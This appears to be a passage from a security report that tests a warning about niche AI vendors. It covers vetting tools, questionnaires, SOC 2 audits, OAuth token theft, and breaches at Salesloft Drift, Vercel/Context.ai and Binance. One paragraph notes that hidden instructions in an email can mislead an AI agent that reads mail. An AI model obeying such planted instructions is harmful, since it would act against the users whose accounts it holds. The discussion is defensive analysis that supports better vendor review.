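The main objection to TrendAI's focus on niche tools is that famous vendors have security failures too. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes a flaw in the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers used weaker models to recover keys and passwords from encrypted records of other models' reasoning, and found thousands of private items in public logs. Millions of customers and extensive outside scrutiny had not prevented the flaw, but the scrutiny presumably helped to find it. Researchers are less likely to spend weeks examining a product with few customers.

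In a report on 136 verified third-party breaches, Black Kite (2026) argues that supply chains now break at their most connected company rather than their weakest. Each breached vendor exposed an average of 5.28 other companies, counting only those publicly identified. This matters more to a national regulator, who cares about the total number of victims, than to a single water utility, which suffers just as much from a breach that affects nobody else. The public record also overrepresents breaches at large vendors, because a breach at a company with thirty customers may never reach the news.

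Evidence on how a vendor's size relates to its security is mixed. Small vendors look far safer in the breakdown that Hinton reports from the AI supplier study, but it covers only logins stolen by malware, not unpatched flaws. Black Kite found such logins at 1.7% of the 8,612 companies with ten or fewer employees, 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000, and 60.0% of larger ones.

But a larger company has more computers that malware can infect, and Black Kite has not calculated a rate per employee. If the smallest companies average five employees, the middle group averages 500, and infections are independent, the published shares imply stolen logins for about 0.34% of employees at the smallest companies and 0.13% in the middle group. The smallest companies would then have the higher rate, reversing the order, though different guesses about headcount could reverse it again. The risk to a customer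 also depends on what each login can open. Most employees of an 800-person company probably can't reach the utility's data, while nearly everyone at the twelve-person start-up might.

Large companies do better in other Black Kite figures. SecurityBrief UK reports that large enterprises that scan for flaws with AI took an average of 14 days to detect one and 21 to fix it, or 35 in total. Medium-sized vendors, smaller software providers and open-source maintainers took 197 days to detect one and 60 to fix it, or 257 in total. The comparison is unfair because it sets large companies that use AI scanning against smaller suppliers in general. Some of the gap may come from the tool or from the kind of company that buys it. SecurityBrief US reports that Dikbiyik expects smaller suppliers to account for a growing share of exploited flaws, but this is a forecast by someone whose company sells supplier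 monitoring.

Many AI vendors, including many small ones, therefore seem to have security weaknesses that a customer should want fixed. It is unclear whether small AI vendors are less secure than large ones, or than small companies that sell other software.

A fair comparison would use the same measure of security for small and large AI vendors and for small and large suppliers of other software. If small suppliers were less secure than large ones by the same margin in both industries, the problem would be size, and a warning about niche AI tools would apply equally to niche accounting software. If AI vendors of every size were less secure than other suppliers, the warning would apply to large AI vendors too. TrendAI's focus on niche AI would make most sense if small AI vendors were less secure than both large AI vendors and small suppliers of other software.

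Black Kite could probably do much of this now, since it has flaw findings and headcounts for thousands of AI companies and studies suppliers in other industries. It would need to report the share of each company's visible systems that have a flaw, as well as the share of companies with at least one flaw, because a company with 500 servers is more likely to have a flawed one than a company with only a few. It should also compare audited and unaudited vendors of the same size, since a vendor is niche partly because it has been little examined, and headcount does not measure that.

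Actual breaches would be a better measure than old software, but they are rare and often secret. A one-year study would need about 1,100 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% yearly breach rate from a 4% one. It would also need a way to learn of every breach, including those the vendors haven't noticed.

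## How organisations vet software and what they miss in AI services

The warning's third premise is that vetting misses niche AI services or misjudges them. Geller reports TrendAI's view that neither the tools nor the processes suit such services. An organisation can check a vendor only after someone notices that staff are using the product, so an obscure service is most likely to escape vetting because nobody has noticed it. The tools and the processes can fail separately. A tool may not detect a service at all, and a process may lead the security officer to ask the wrong questions and approve a service.

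At the water utility, a full review of the sewer-video start-up would have seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Traffic logs, sign-in records, expense claims | A list of services in use |
| Questionnaire | The utility's questions and the start-up's answers | The start-up's own account of its security |
| Audit report or certificate | An outside auditor's examination | An opinion on the start-up's controls, or a certificate |
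| Security rating | Whatever a scanner can see from the internet | A score |
| Technical test | A hired tester's attempts to break in | A list of flaws |
| Contract | The findings so far and each side's demands | Promises, and remedies if the start-up breaks them |
| Later review | Updated documents and news of changes | Renewed or withdrawn approval |

### Discovering that a service is in use

The usual method is to compare traffic logs with an application catalogue, as Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps does. According to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, the product's catalogue lists over 31,000 apps, and by default it can't discover unlisted ones.

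If the sewer-video site is missing from the catalogue, the utility's log still records that an office computer sent two gigabytes to the site's address. But the entry has no name, category or risk score, and a security officer who works from the list of discovered apps won't see it. The officer can suggest the site to Microsoft or add it by hand as a custom app, but must already know about the site to do either. After either step, Microsoft explains, the product can match the logs to the site and report how many people use it and how much data they send.

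This is good evidence for the third premise, because Microsoft has no reason to exaggerate a limit of its own product. Microsoft's customer guidance also lists industry-specific AI services among the tools that turn up in network traffic without formal approval. This evidence doesn't show how many niche services the catalogues lack. An easy test would be to check how many of the 1,468 AI tools that TrendAI saw in only one industry appear in its competitors' catalogues. If nine in ten did, this gap would hardly matter.

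The catalogues are growing. Microsoft once counted over 400 apps in its generative AI category and later more than 1,000, out of over 34,000 in the whole catalogue. Zscaler recognises about 3,500 AI applications, but the two companies define the term differently, so the gap doesn't show how many Microsoft has missed.

A catalogue can also list a service under a heading where nobody looks for AI. Trend Micro's primary-service test would place the sewer-video site among its "AI-Powered End-User Applications". Microsoft's generative AI category covers apps that can generate content such as text, images and videos. The site mostly marks cracks in videos that the utility already has, so a Microsoft analyst might reasonably file it under data analytics or operations management. An officer who filtered the list for generative AI would then miss it. This is less harmful than if the catalogue omitted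 the site, since it still appears in the full list, where the size of the uploads might attract attention.

Trend Micro's test has the opposite weakness, since it misses AI added to other software, such as the chatbot in the maintenance-planning package. Trend Micro lists Notion AI separately, but it is unlikely to do the same for a package with eighty customers.

Some start-ups run their sites on a hosting company's domain, so the log may show only the host's name. Microsoft's product could split an app's traffic by subdomain, the part of a web address that might identify the start-up, and it tagged subdomains it couldn't match as "Other". But Microsoft scheduled that feature for removal by the end of 2025. Blocking a known service is also unreliable, because a vendor may use different addresses for its website and its phone app, and the catalogue may lack one of them.

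Monitoring software can miss even famous AI services. In *Defender for Cloud Apps Generative AI Category*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Long (2024) wrote that Defender for Cloud Apps had found over 100 applications at his organisation but no generative AI, although he had opened ChatGPT and Gemini on his own device to test it. This is one user's complaint, and a set-up mistake may have been the cause.

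Microsoft computes a risk score for listed apps from more than 90 factors. The general factors include the vendor's founding year and popularity, so a niche vendor can lose points for being new and little used. Age and popularity are doubtful measures of security, though they may fairly indicate whether the company will survive. In June 2026 TrendAI published *Stars Don't Save You*, which compared security flaws in public MCP servers with the servers' popularity, activity and vetting. Its subtitle states that popularity is not security. MCP servers are only one kind of AI software, but the result is a reason not to rely on popularity when vetting other kinds.

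Missing information could also change the score a lot, depending on one checkbox that controls whether unknown values are included. Suppose a category has ten equally weighted factors, and Microsoft knows only three of them for the start-up, each scoring 10 out of 10. If the utility leaves out the unknown values, the start-up scores 10. If it includes them and each counts as zero, the start-up scores 3. These numbers are invented, and Microsoft says only that including unknown values lowers the score.

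Sign-in records cover some of what traffic logs miss. If an engineer signs in to a transcription site with her work account, the utility's identity system normally records the site's name and the permissions she gave it, but it records nothing if she creates a separate password for the site. Expense claims reveal paid subscriptions, though a card statement may show a payment company instead of the product. A free account with its own password, opened on a personal phone, does not appear in traffic logs, sign-in records or expense claims.

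### Questionnaires, audit reports and certificates

Once the officer knows about the start-up, they usually send it a questionnaire. Two common templates are the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) and the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Vendors answer each CAIQ question with yes, no or not applicable, with space to justify the answer.

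Vendors supply the answers themselves, and the Dragos experiment showed that even honest answers can be wrong. A small start-up may have no security staff, and the founder who fills in the form may tick "yes" to encryption without knowing whether it covers backups. A company that offers its service for free has little reason to answer at all.

An audit report is stronger evidence than a vendor's own answers because an outsider has checked some of them. The most common type in the United States is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes SOC reports as examinations in which accountants evaluate a service company's controls over its customers' data. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as removing an employee's access on the day they leave. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date.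 In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, so a two-month-old start-up can't have a meaningful one yet.

*The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a Journal of Accountancy podcast, covers, among other topics, why a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report contains an auditor's opinion, and a Type II report also lists the tests and any failures the auditor found. Two vendors can therefore both "have SOC 2" with very different results, and the utility has to read both reports to learn which is better.

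The officer also needs to check what the audit covered. The vendor decides which subjects to include beyond security. The auditor may also leave out companies the vendor relies on, which accountants call the carve-out method. A report on the permit-drafting website could then describe the website's controls in detail but only mention the model provider that receives every prompt.

According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, auditors still use criteria from 2017, with explanatory points revised in 2022. The criteria predate current AI products, but they cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which apply to an AI vendor as well as to a payroll company. Their age therefore isn't a serious defect, though it does mean that a clean report may not cover whether the vendor trains models on customers' text.

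Accountants have begun to doubt some of the reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes technology companies that widely advertise quicker, cheaper reports, and accountants who fear for the quality of the work. The American Institute of CPAs, which sets the standards, planned closer monitoring from June 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that the institute's staff would give extra guidance to accountants who inspect other firms' SOC 2 work, contacting them early in each inspection. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, discusses allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, and warns customers not to treat a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. Small vendors have the least money for a slow, thorough audit, so these doubts probably apply to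 them more than to Microsoft or Google.

A poor report can also raise the vendor's score in a catalogue. Microsoft's product automatically extracts whether an app complies with SOC 2, and it gives a yes-or-no property either 10 points or none. A hasty report could therefore earn as many points as a careful one. An officer who sees a good catalogue score and a SOC 2 report might treat them as independent evidence, even though the score is partly based on the report.

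A certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard, confirms that a company has a working system for managing information-security risks within a stated scope. A certificate for one office or product may not cover the service the utility is buying.

Many niche vendors probably have neither document. TrustAtlas' *State of AI Vendor Risk 2026* (2026) found that 120 of the 162 AI vendors in its catalogue, or 74%, held a SOC 2 Type II report. TrustAtlas doesn't identify its staff. Its catalogue most likely favours well-known vendors, so the share among obscure ones is probably lower. When the start-up has neither document, the officer must reject it, rely on its own answers, or pay for a test.

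### Ratings, tests, contracts and later reviews

A security rating requires nothing from the vendor, so it can cover a company that has never answered a questionnaire. But like Black Kite's scan, it can flag a vendor that isn't exposed and miss problems that aren't visible from outside. If a start-up rents its servers, email and login system from large cloud companies, its rating may mostly reflect those companies' security.

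A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system. It can reveal flaws that appear only after login, which a rating misses and a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal. But it often costs thousands of pounds and requires the vendor's permission. The start-up's permission doesn't extend to its model provider, so the tester has to stop where the utility's text leaves the start-up's systems. The test also covers only one version of the product, and a small team may release a new one the following week.

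The contract turns the vendor's statements into promises, for example to delete footage after 90 days or to report a breach within two days. A large utility may have more bargaining power over a twelve-person start-up than over Microsoft, which can make niche vendors easier to negotiate with. Enforcing the promises is harder. If a breach costs the utility £500,000 and the start-up has £60,000 in the bank and no insurance, the right to damages is worth little. An engineer who opens a free account accepts the vendor's standard terms, probably without reading them.

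Later reviews are meant to catch changes, but a yearly review will usually catch them too late if the product changes every month. The start-up might change its hosting company, be sold, or replace its AI model soon after the officer signs the approval. Large vendors often tell customers in advance when they add a subprocessor, but a small vendor may not keep a list of its subprocessors.

### What older reviews did not ask about AI

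An officer reviewing a payroll system would ask who can log in, how the vendor encrypts the records and when it applies fixes. The answers to five further questions can change the decision on an AI service.

If the permit-drafting website sends prompts through a router, even the website's owner may not know which model provider received each one.

*How long does each company keep the prompts?* The website may delete its copy after a day while the provider keeps one for a month. The officer needs an answer for every company in the chain, and for logs and backups too.

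*Does anyone use the text to train a model?* A vendor can't easily remove what a model has learned from a file, even after deleting the file. Some vendors train on text from free users but not from paying customers, so the answer can depend on whether the engineer opened a free or a paid account.

A supplier can change the model behind a service after a customer has approved it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the utility approved the sewer-video service after it found 95% of the cracks in a trial. The start-up then switches to a cheaper model that finds 85%. The website looks the same and no security control has failed, but the utility now misses three times as many cracks. A model can also get worse without being replaced, because the pipes or pumps it describes change. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the US cyber agency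 CISA and its Australian counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate, counts such drift among the significant risks of using AI in control systems.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software. An ordinary calendar add-on with permission to read email might be programmed to look only for meeting invitations. An agent with the same permission chooses which messages to read as it works, and hidden instructions in an email can sometimes mislead it. The officer therefore needs to ask what the permission allows in the worst case and which actions need a person's approval.

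Good reviewers asked about subprocessors and data retention in cloud software long before chatbots, and Microsoft's catalogue includes data retention policy among its legal factors. AI makes the answers more complicated. An old questionnaire is most likely to lack suitable questions about model training, model changes and agents.

The template writers have partly caught up. On 23 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, an AI edition of its questionnaire. It includes self-assessment questions for each control, space for evidence, and a classification by stage of an AI system's life. The questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which had 243 controls in 18 domains at its first release, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*. The security company Tripwire writes that the controls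 apply to prompt and training data, plugins, caching and the services that coordinate models. These controls cover most of the topics in the five questions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* assigns responsibility for each control to the model provider, the company that builds the application, the customer, or several of them together, and offers separate guidance for different roles. Old questionnaires were written for a single vendor that could answer everything. The matrix suits a small vendor well, because the vendor can answer for its own website and refer a utility to the model provider for the rest.

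The template is useful only if vendors fill it in. If the start-up spent 20 minutes on each of the 243 controls, it would need 81 hours, or about two weeks of one employee's time. It could then publish the answers in the Alliance's public registry and reuse them for every customer. Not every AI company has switched to the new template. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026) records an AI inference service that used the general questionnaire when it joined the registry on 29 June, six days after the new release. One listing can't show how common this is, and the company may have begun its answers months earlier.

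It is less certain whether the SIG includes the five questions. GLACIS (2026) says that questionnaires such as the SIG and the CAIQ focus on IT infrastructure, including network security, access and encryption. But GLACIS promotes its own AI questionnaire, and the SIG is revised regularly. An officer who uses the SIG should check the current edition for the five questions and add any that are missing.

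ISO 42001, a 2023 standard, covers how a company manages the AI systems it develops or uses, including how it assesses their effects and deals with suppliers. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a management system in place, but the utility can't learn from it how many days the start-up keeps prompts or which company runs its model. Certificates are also rare. TrustAtlas found them at only 8 of its 162 vendors.

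TrendAI's complaint therefore applies more to discovery tools than to the newest questionnaires, because an officer who knows about a service can now find suitable questions to ask.

### A backlog that never clears

Finding more services also means having more to review. Suppose, using invented figures, that the water utility buys a better discovery tool and finds 400 AI services in use. If a full review of each takes 15 hours, the backlog is 6,000 hours of work. With 40 staff hours a week for reviews, clearing it would take nearly three years.

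That assumes nobody adopts anything new in the meantime. If five new services appear each week, reviewing those alone takes 75 hours. The staff can complete 40 ÷ 15, or about 2.7, reviews a week, so the backlog grows by about 2.3 services a week and reaches 521 after a year.

The utility could instead sort the services by the data and access they receive. Someone first spends 15 minutes on each service finding out who uses it and for what. Services that receive confidential data or can access the utility's systems get the full 15-hour review. Those that receive ordinary internal documents get a two-hour check, and those that receive nothing sensitive get no further review. Suppose 10% fall into the top group and 30% into the middle one.

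Sorting all 400 services takes 100 hours, the 40 full reviews take 600 and the 120 short checks take 240, for a total of 940 hours. The five new services each week now take 11.75 hours on average, which leaves 28.25 hours a week for the backlog. Staff can clear it in about 33 weeks, or finish the top group in about 25 if they do those reviews first.

The result depends heavily on the size of the top group, which needs a full review. In the table, only the size of this group changes, and the middle group stays at 30%.

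| Share needing a full review | Hours a week for new services | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.75 | 33 weeks |
| 20% | 19.25 | 74 weeks |
| 30% | 26.75 | 162 weeks |
| 50% | 41.75 | Never |

A cautious officer who puts half of the services in the top group will still have a backlog, while one who puts too few there will clear it but approve services that deserved a closer look. If 5% of the 240 services she places in the lowest-risk group don't belong there, 12 services with sensitive data or access will go unreviewed.

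Mistakes are likely because the sorting relies on what staff say about a service, and their use of it can change. An engineer might sign up for a writing assistant to edit a retirement speech and a month later paste in a report on pump faults. Sorting services by access is more reliable than sorting them by data, because the utility can check its identity system to see which services can open its mailboxes and files.

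### Whether AI differs from other small software

One objection to TrendAI's warning is that small software vendors have always escaped review. Long before ChatGPT, employees uploaded contracts to free file converters, pasted letters into translation websites and installed browser extensions that nobody had approved. Security teams called this shadow IT, and application catalogues exist because of it. If AI services are just the latest example, TrendAI has described an old weakness in vetting rather than a new problem specific to AI.

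One reply is that AI services receive free-form, confidential text. A payroll form has boxes for names and salaries, so a reviewer can tell in advance what the vendor will hold. A chatbot accepts any text, and a transcription app records whatever people say in the room. The difference is one of degree, since file converters and translation websites also accepted free-form content, but far more kinds of work now involve typing or speaking freely into an outside service. This weakens any process that approves a product for one type of data and then trusts staff to enter only that type.

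Vendors also add AI to products the organisation has already approved. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026), an article that promotes a guide from the security company Sygnia, lists approved platforms, plugins and vendor tools among the ways AI enters a company. Related figures come from the Google-owned security company Wiz, which studied configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026). Techzine reports that, among organisations that run AI models in their own environments, Wiz found 68% got at least some of them inside third-party software, and 18% got them only that way.

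A new AI feature can change what an approved product does with a customer's data, and an officer who reviewed the product in 2023 had no reason to ask about it. Ordinary updates could do this too, but they less often sent the customer's documents to another company. The Wiz figures don't show such a transfer, though, because a model that runs in the customer's own environment doesn't have to send text anywhere. More importantly, added AI features are a poor reason to worry about niche vendors in particular, because many of the products that gain them come from large, well-examined companies. The remedy is to review approved products again.

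The remaining reply is that AI services appear faster than other software did. Zscaler's count of AI applications and the exposed AI software that Pogorelec describes both grew quickly, though better recognition and two popular programs may explain much of the growth. Smartphone apps also multiplied quickly. Speed still matters, because a review process can handle new services only up to a certain rate. In the example, the utility keeps up without any sorting if two new services arrive each week, but falls further behind every week if three do. A real utility could tell from its own discovery records, but not from worldwide growth figures, whether new services arrive faster than it can review them.

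## How a breach at an AI vendor reaches its customers

The warning's fourth premise is that a failure at a niche AI vendor can seriously harm an operator. For that to happen, an attacker who breaks into the vendor must be able to reach something the operator values. The four main routes are the data the vendor already holds, the access tokens and keys it stores, the software it runs on the operator's machines, and the other companies it depends on.

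### The four routes

An attacker who breaks into the sewer-video start-up can copy the water utility's footage, along with any maps and notes that engineers uploaded with it, and the utility can't undo the copying. The loss depends mostly on how much of the uploaded data the start-up keeps. If it deletes footage after 90 days instead of five years, the attacker will find about a twentieth as much. Encryption offers limited protection because the start-up's software has to decrypt a video to look for cracks, and an attacker who controls that software can usually decrypt it too.

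A vendor may also store *access tokens* for its customers' other systems. These digital keys let one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Someone who steals a token can collect data the vendor never held, including emails that arrive after the break-in, and may also be able to send or change things. The damage depends on the tokens' permissions, how many accounts customers have connected, and how soon someone cancels the tokens.

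Some vendors supply software that runs on the customer's own computers, such as a browser extension that summarises web pages or a desktop agent that opens files and fills in forms. An attacker who controls the vendor's update system can send a harmful version to every customer, and many computers will install it automatically. An extension with permission to read every page can read an engineer's webmail once she has logged in, and a desktop agent may be able to do nearly anything she can. The damage is smaller if her account has few rights on the computer, or if security software detects the odd behaviour.

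Attackers can also reach those computers without breaking into a vendor. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the malware-checking service VirusTotal found harmful add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The add-ons looked like ordinary automation packages but carried programs that steal logins or let an outsider control the computer.

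The fourth route runs through the vendor's own suppliers. A breach at a model provider exposes customers' prompts, as the canary-token experiment showed. A tampered software package inside the vendor's product may give the attacker the vendor's own keys, which would open the other three routes. Pogorelec also describes incidents from March 2026 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, linked to a group called TeamPCP. The group compromised software that other organisations relied on, and stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services. A vendor can reduce this risk by sending each supplier only what it needs. The utility has less control, because it usually has no contract with those suppliers and may not know who they are.

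### How one grant of access works

Suppose an engineer at the utility connects an AI assistant to her work mailbox so that it can draft replies. Most services handle this with a standard called OAuth, in roughly these steps:

1. The engineer clicks "connect" on the assistant's website, which sends her browser to the mail provider.
2. She logs in there with her password and a code from her phone. The assistant's vendor sees neither.
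3. The mail provider lists the permissions the assistant wants, such as reading all her mail, sending mail in her name, and keeping its access while she is away. She agrees.
4. The provider issues two tokens to the vendor. The first opens the mailbox and often lasts about an hour. The second, a *refresh token*, may last for months, and the vendor can exchange it for a new short-lived token whenever it needs one.
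5. The vendor stores the refresh token, often alongside those of its other customers.

From then on, the vendor's server presents a token each time it fetches her mail. The provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request. It doesn't ask for a password or a code, because the engineer supplied both in the second step and the token is evidence of that. A thief who presents the same token can also fetch her mail without logging in, so the second login factor doesn't stop the thief.

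Changing the password may not help either, because the token doesn't contain the password and the provider can go on accepting it. Some providers cancel certain tokens when a user changes her password, so the utility's security officer needs to know the provider's rule. Deleting her account with the assistant may also fail, since the vendor may still have the token. The reliable fix is to revoke the assistant's access at the mail provider, which stops the refresh token from working. A short-lived token issued a few minutes earlier may still work until it expires.

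A stolen refresh token may be useless on its own, because the provider usually also requires a secret that belongs to the vendor's app. But an attacker who is deep inside the vendor's systems can often take that secret too. The token's permissions also limit what the attacker can reach. A token for the engineer's calendar doesn't give access to her mail, and a token for her mailbox doesn't give access to a colleague's unless an administrator has granted the assistant access to the whole organisation.

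The utility may find the theft hard to notice. The thief's requests go straight to the mail provider without crossing the utility's network, and the provider's log lists them under the name of an app the engineer approved. An unfamiliar internet address may be the only sign of the theft. TrendAI warned about the trust relationships that create this danger. In an analysis of the Vercel breach described below, Trend Micro argues that such relationships let attackers move between companies while bypassing the defences around each company's network.

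### Salesloft's Drift chat agent, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests. These connections used OAuth tokens. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

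Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They took details of users and support cases, among other records, then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. A support case can contain a password that someone pasted in while asking for help. The thieves could therefore use one stolen token to find keys to systems that the customer had never connected to Drift.

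SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the campaign affected hundreds of customers' separate Salesforce environments, called instances. Salesforce accepted the tokens as genuine, so the thieves did not need a flaw in its core platform. They deleted the jobs they had run, but the logs survived, so customers could still look for evidence of the theft. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.

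Salesloft at first indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of mailboxes on Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations. Google revoked the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A customer who had relied on Salesloft's first statement might have left other tokens working for another week.

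The email thefts also show how narrow permissions can limit a breach. The thieves could reach only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies. The investigators told customers to revoke tokens as well as reset the passwords of associated accounts, which supports the earlier point about passwords.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel provides tools for building web applications and runs the servers that host many of them. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) reports that investors valued Vercel at $9.3 billion the year before the breach. One of Vercel's employees used Context.ai, an online service that automates business tasks with AI.

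In a bulletin first published on 19 April, Vercel (2026) traced the attack to a breach of Context.ai. The attacker used access gained there to take over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, and used that to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' *environment variables*. These settings, which a program reads when it runs, often include database passwords and keys to other services.

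Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked. Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but they can still contain passwords and keys, which the company told customers to treat as potentially exposed. It also warned that deleting a Vercel project would not be enough, because a stolen database password would still work.

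Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first identified "a limited subset" of customers, then found a small number of additional accounts. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Harmful code in those packages could have reached the many developers who install them. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

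The start of the attack is less certain. Trend Micro dates it to about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai, and says the attackers then used the company's Google Workspace tokens. Vercel doesn't mention the malware in its bulletin, but says the breach involved the AI tool's OAuth app and may have affected hundreds of the tool's users at many organisations. Vercel also doesn't explain how the attacker got from the AI tool to control of an entire Google account. A token normally gives only the permissions the user approved, so the attacker may have had very broad permissions or needed another step.

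Several trust relationships made the attack possible. Google's systems allowed access through Context.ai, and control of the employee's Google account was enough to get into Vercel. A customer's database would accept a password stolen from Vercel. A company could therefore lose control of its database because of an AI tool that its staff had never used, and no review of its direct vendors would have included that tool.

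### How well the two cases fit the warning

Context.ai fits the definition of a niche vendor better than Drift does. Vercel describes it as small and says it has hundreds of users, which meets the first half of the definition, but it is unclear how closely outsiders had examined it. Drift does not fit. McDermott calls it popular, and its popularity made the breach worse, because the thieves used it to reach hundreds of Salesforce environments.

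It is also unclear whether the customers had vetted either product. Hundreds of companies used Drift, and their checks probably ranged from a full review to none. Connecting a product to a company's Salesforce records usually requires an administrator's approval, so Drift was probably not shadow AI at most of these companies. Vercel says that an employee used Context.ai but does not say whether the company had approved it. Commentators who present the case as an example of shadow AI are therefore assuming that it had not.

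Ordinary vetting would probably not have caught the fault at Salesloft. If a customer had sent it a questionnaire in July 2025 asking whether anyone had broken in, Salesloft might well have honestly answered no. Salesforce also listed Drift in its app store, and it normally reviews an app's security before listing it. A very good audit might have found weaknesses in the development platform, but most customers can't commission one.

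Timing is the main difficulty in reviewing Context.ai. If the infection happened in February 2026, a review in January could have found careless practices but not the infection. A later check might have found it. Some security-rating companies, including Black Kite, search data stolen by malware for the logins of a vendor's staff. A customer alerted to stolen Context.ai logins could have disconnected Context.ai before April. But those logins may never have appeared in data that a rating company could see.

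Vetting can be useful even when it misses a vendor's security flaw, because a reviewer can also ask how much a customer would lose in a breach. A reviewer of Drift might have found nothing wrong with Salesloft but still asked why a chat agent needed access to old support cases. Limiting that access, or removing passwords from the cases, would have reduced what the thieves could steal.

Services that hold tokens to work accounts also look easier to discover than an obscure website. Vercel published the identifier of the compromised app so that Google Workspace administrators could check whether anyone in their organisation had connected it. That check relies on the organisation's record of approved connections, not on an application catalogue, so it works even for a product that no security company has heard of. TrendAI's complaint about tools that miss niche services is therefore weaker here,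 although someone still has to check the record.

Neither case is a confirmed example of harm to an infrastructure operator. Google did not name the organisations whose Salesforce data the thieves took, and Vercel did not name its affected customers. The hundreds of Drift customers may well have included a telephone company or a hospital group, but that is a guess. Vercel itself may count as an infrastructure operator, since some laws treat cloud hosting as critical infrastructure, but it doesn't run a water supply or a power grid. Even if an operator did lose sales records or a database password, that would not show that its physical services were affected.

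The two thefts largely did not depend on AI. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, calls Drift an AI chat agent, but the thieves used its tokens, and tokens from an ordinary marketing program would have worked the same way. AI may still make such thefts more common or more damaging, because an assistant is more useful when it can read a person's mail, calendar and files, which gives vendors a reason to ask for broad permissions. Researchers could test this by comparing the permissions that AI products and other software request from the same mail provider.

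### When the AI tool belongs to the victim

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using the company's internal AI tool among others. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, said only that the incident might involve an engineer's compromised laptop. The company gave a fuller account on 3 November.

The campaign began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer its cryptocurrency, installed a tampered copy of a developer tool. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but that the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. For the interview, he downloaded a coding assignment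 containing malware onto his work computer, and Binance's security software didn't detect it.

According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the attacker reached the AI tool from the second engineer's computer on 20 October and used it to compromise the computers of two colleagues on the wallet team. One of these computers held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software on Binance's systems. On 29 October, the attacker used credentials stolen from that engineer to run a malicious program, and the first transfers left Binance's wallets that evening.

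Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, puts the total at $6.34 billion, of which Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, or 45%. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied responsibility. To end the theft, Binance had to cancel the attackers' authorisations as well as suspend withdrawals, and it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to cancel them. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. The Drift tokens posed a similar problem over a longer period, since attackers can keep using stolen authority until someone cancels it.

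Binance has not explained what the AI tool did or how the attacker used it to take over other computers. The attacker might have found another way without the tool, since the fake interview and the stored token would have worked against a company with no AI. Still, the tool mattered enough for Binance to rebuild it and its access controls afterwards. Checking outside AI vendors would probably not have revealed the problem, but a review of the internal tool might have, if it had covered what someone could do with the tool from a single compromised laptop.

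The same gap could exist at the water utility. Suppose its staff use a model from a large, well-examined provider to build an assistant that searches maintenance records and opens repair requests. An attacker who takes over one engineer's computer could use the assistant to find every record it can access, even if the engineer never needed most of them. The model provider would have done nothing wrong, and the assistant would not appear on a list of niche AI services.

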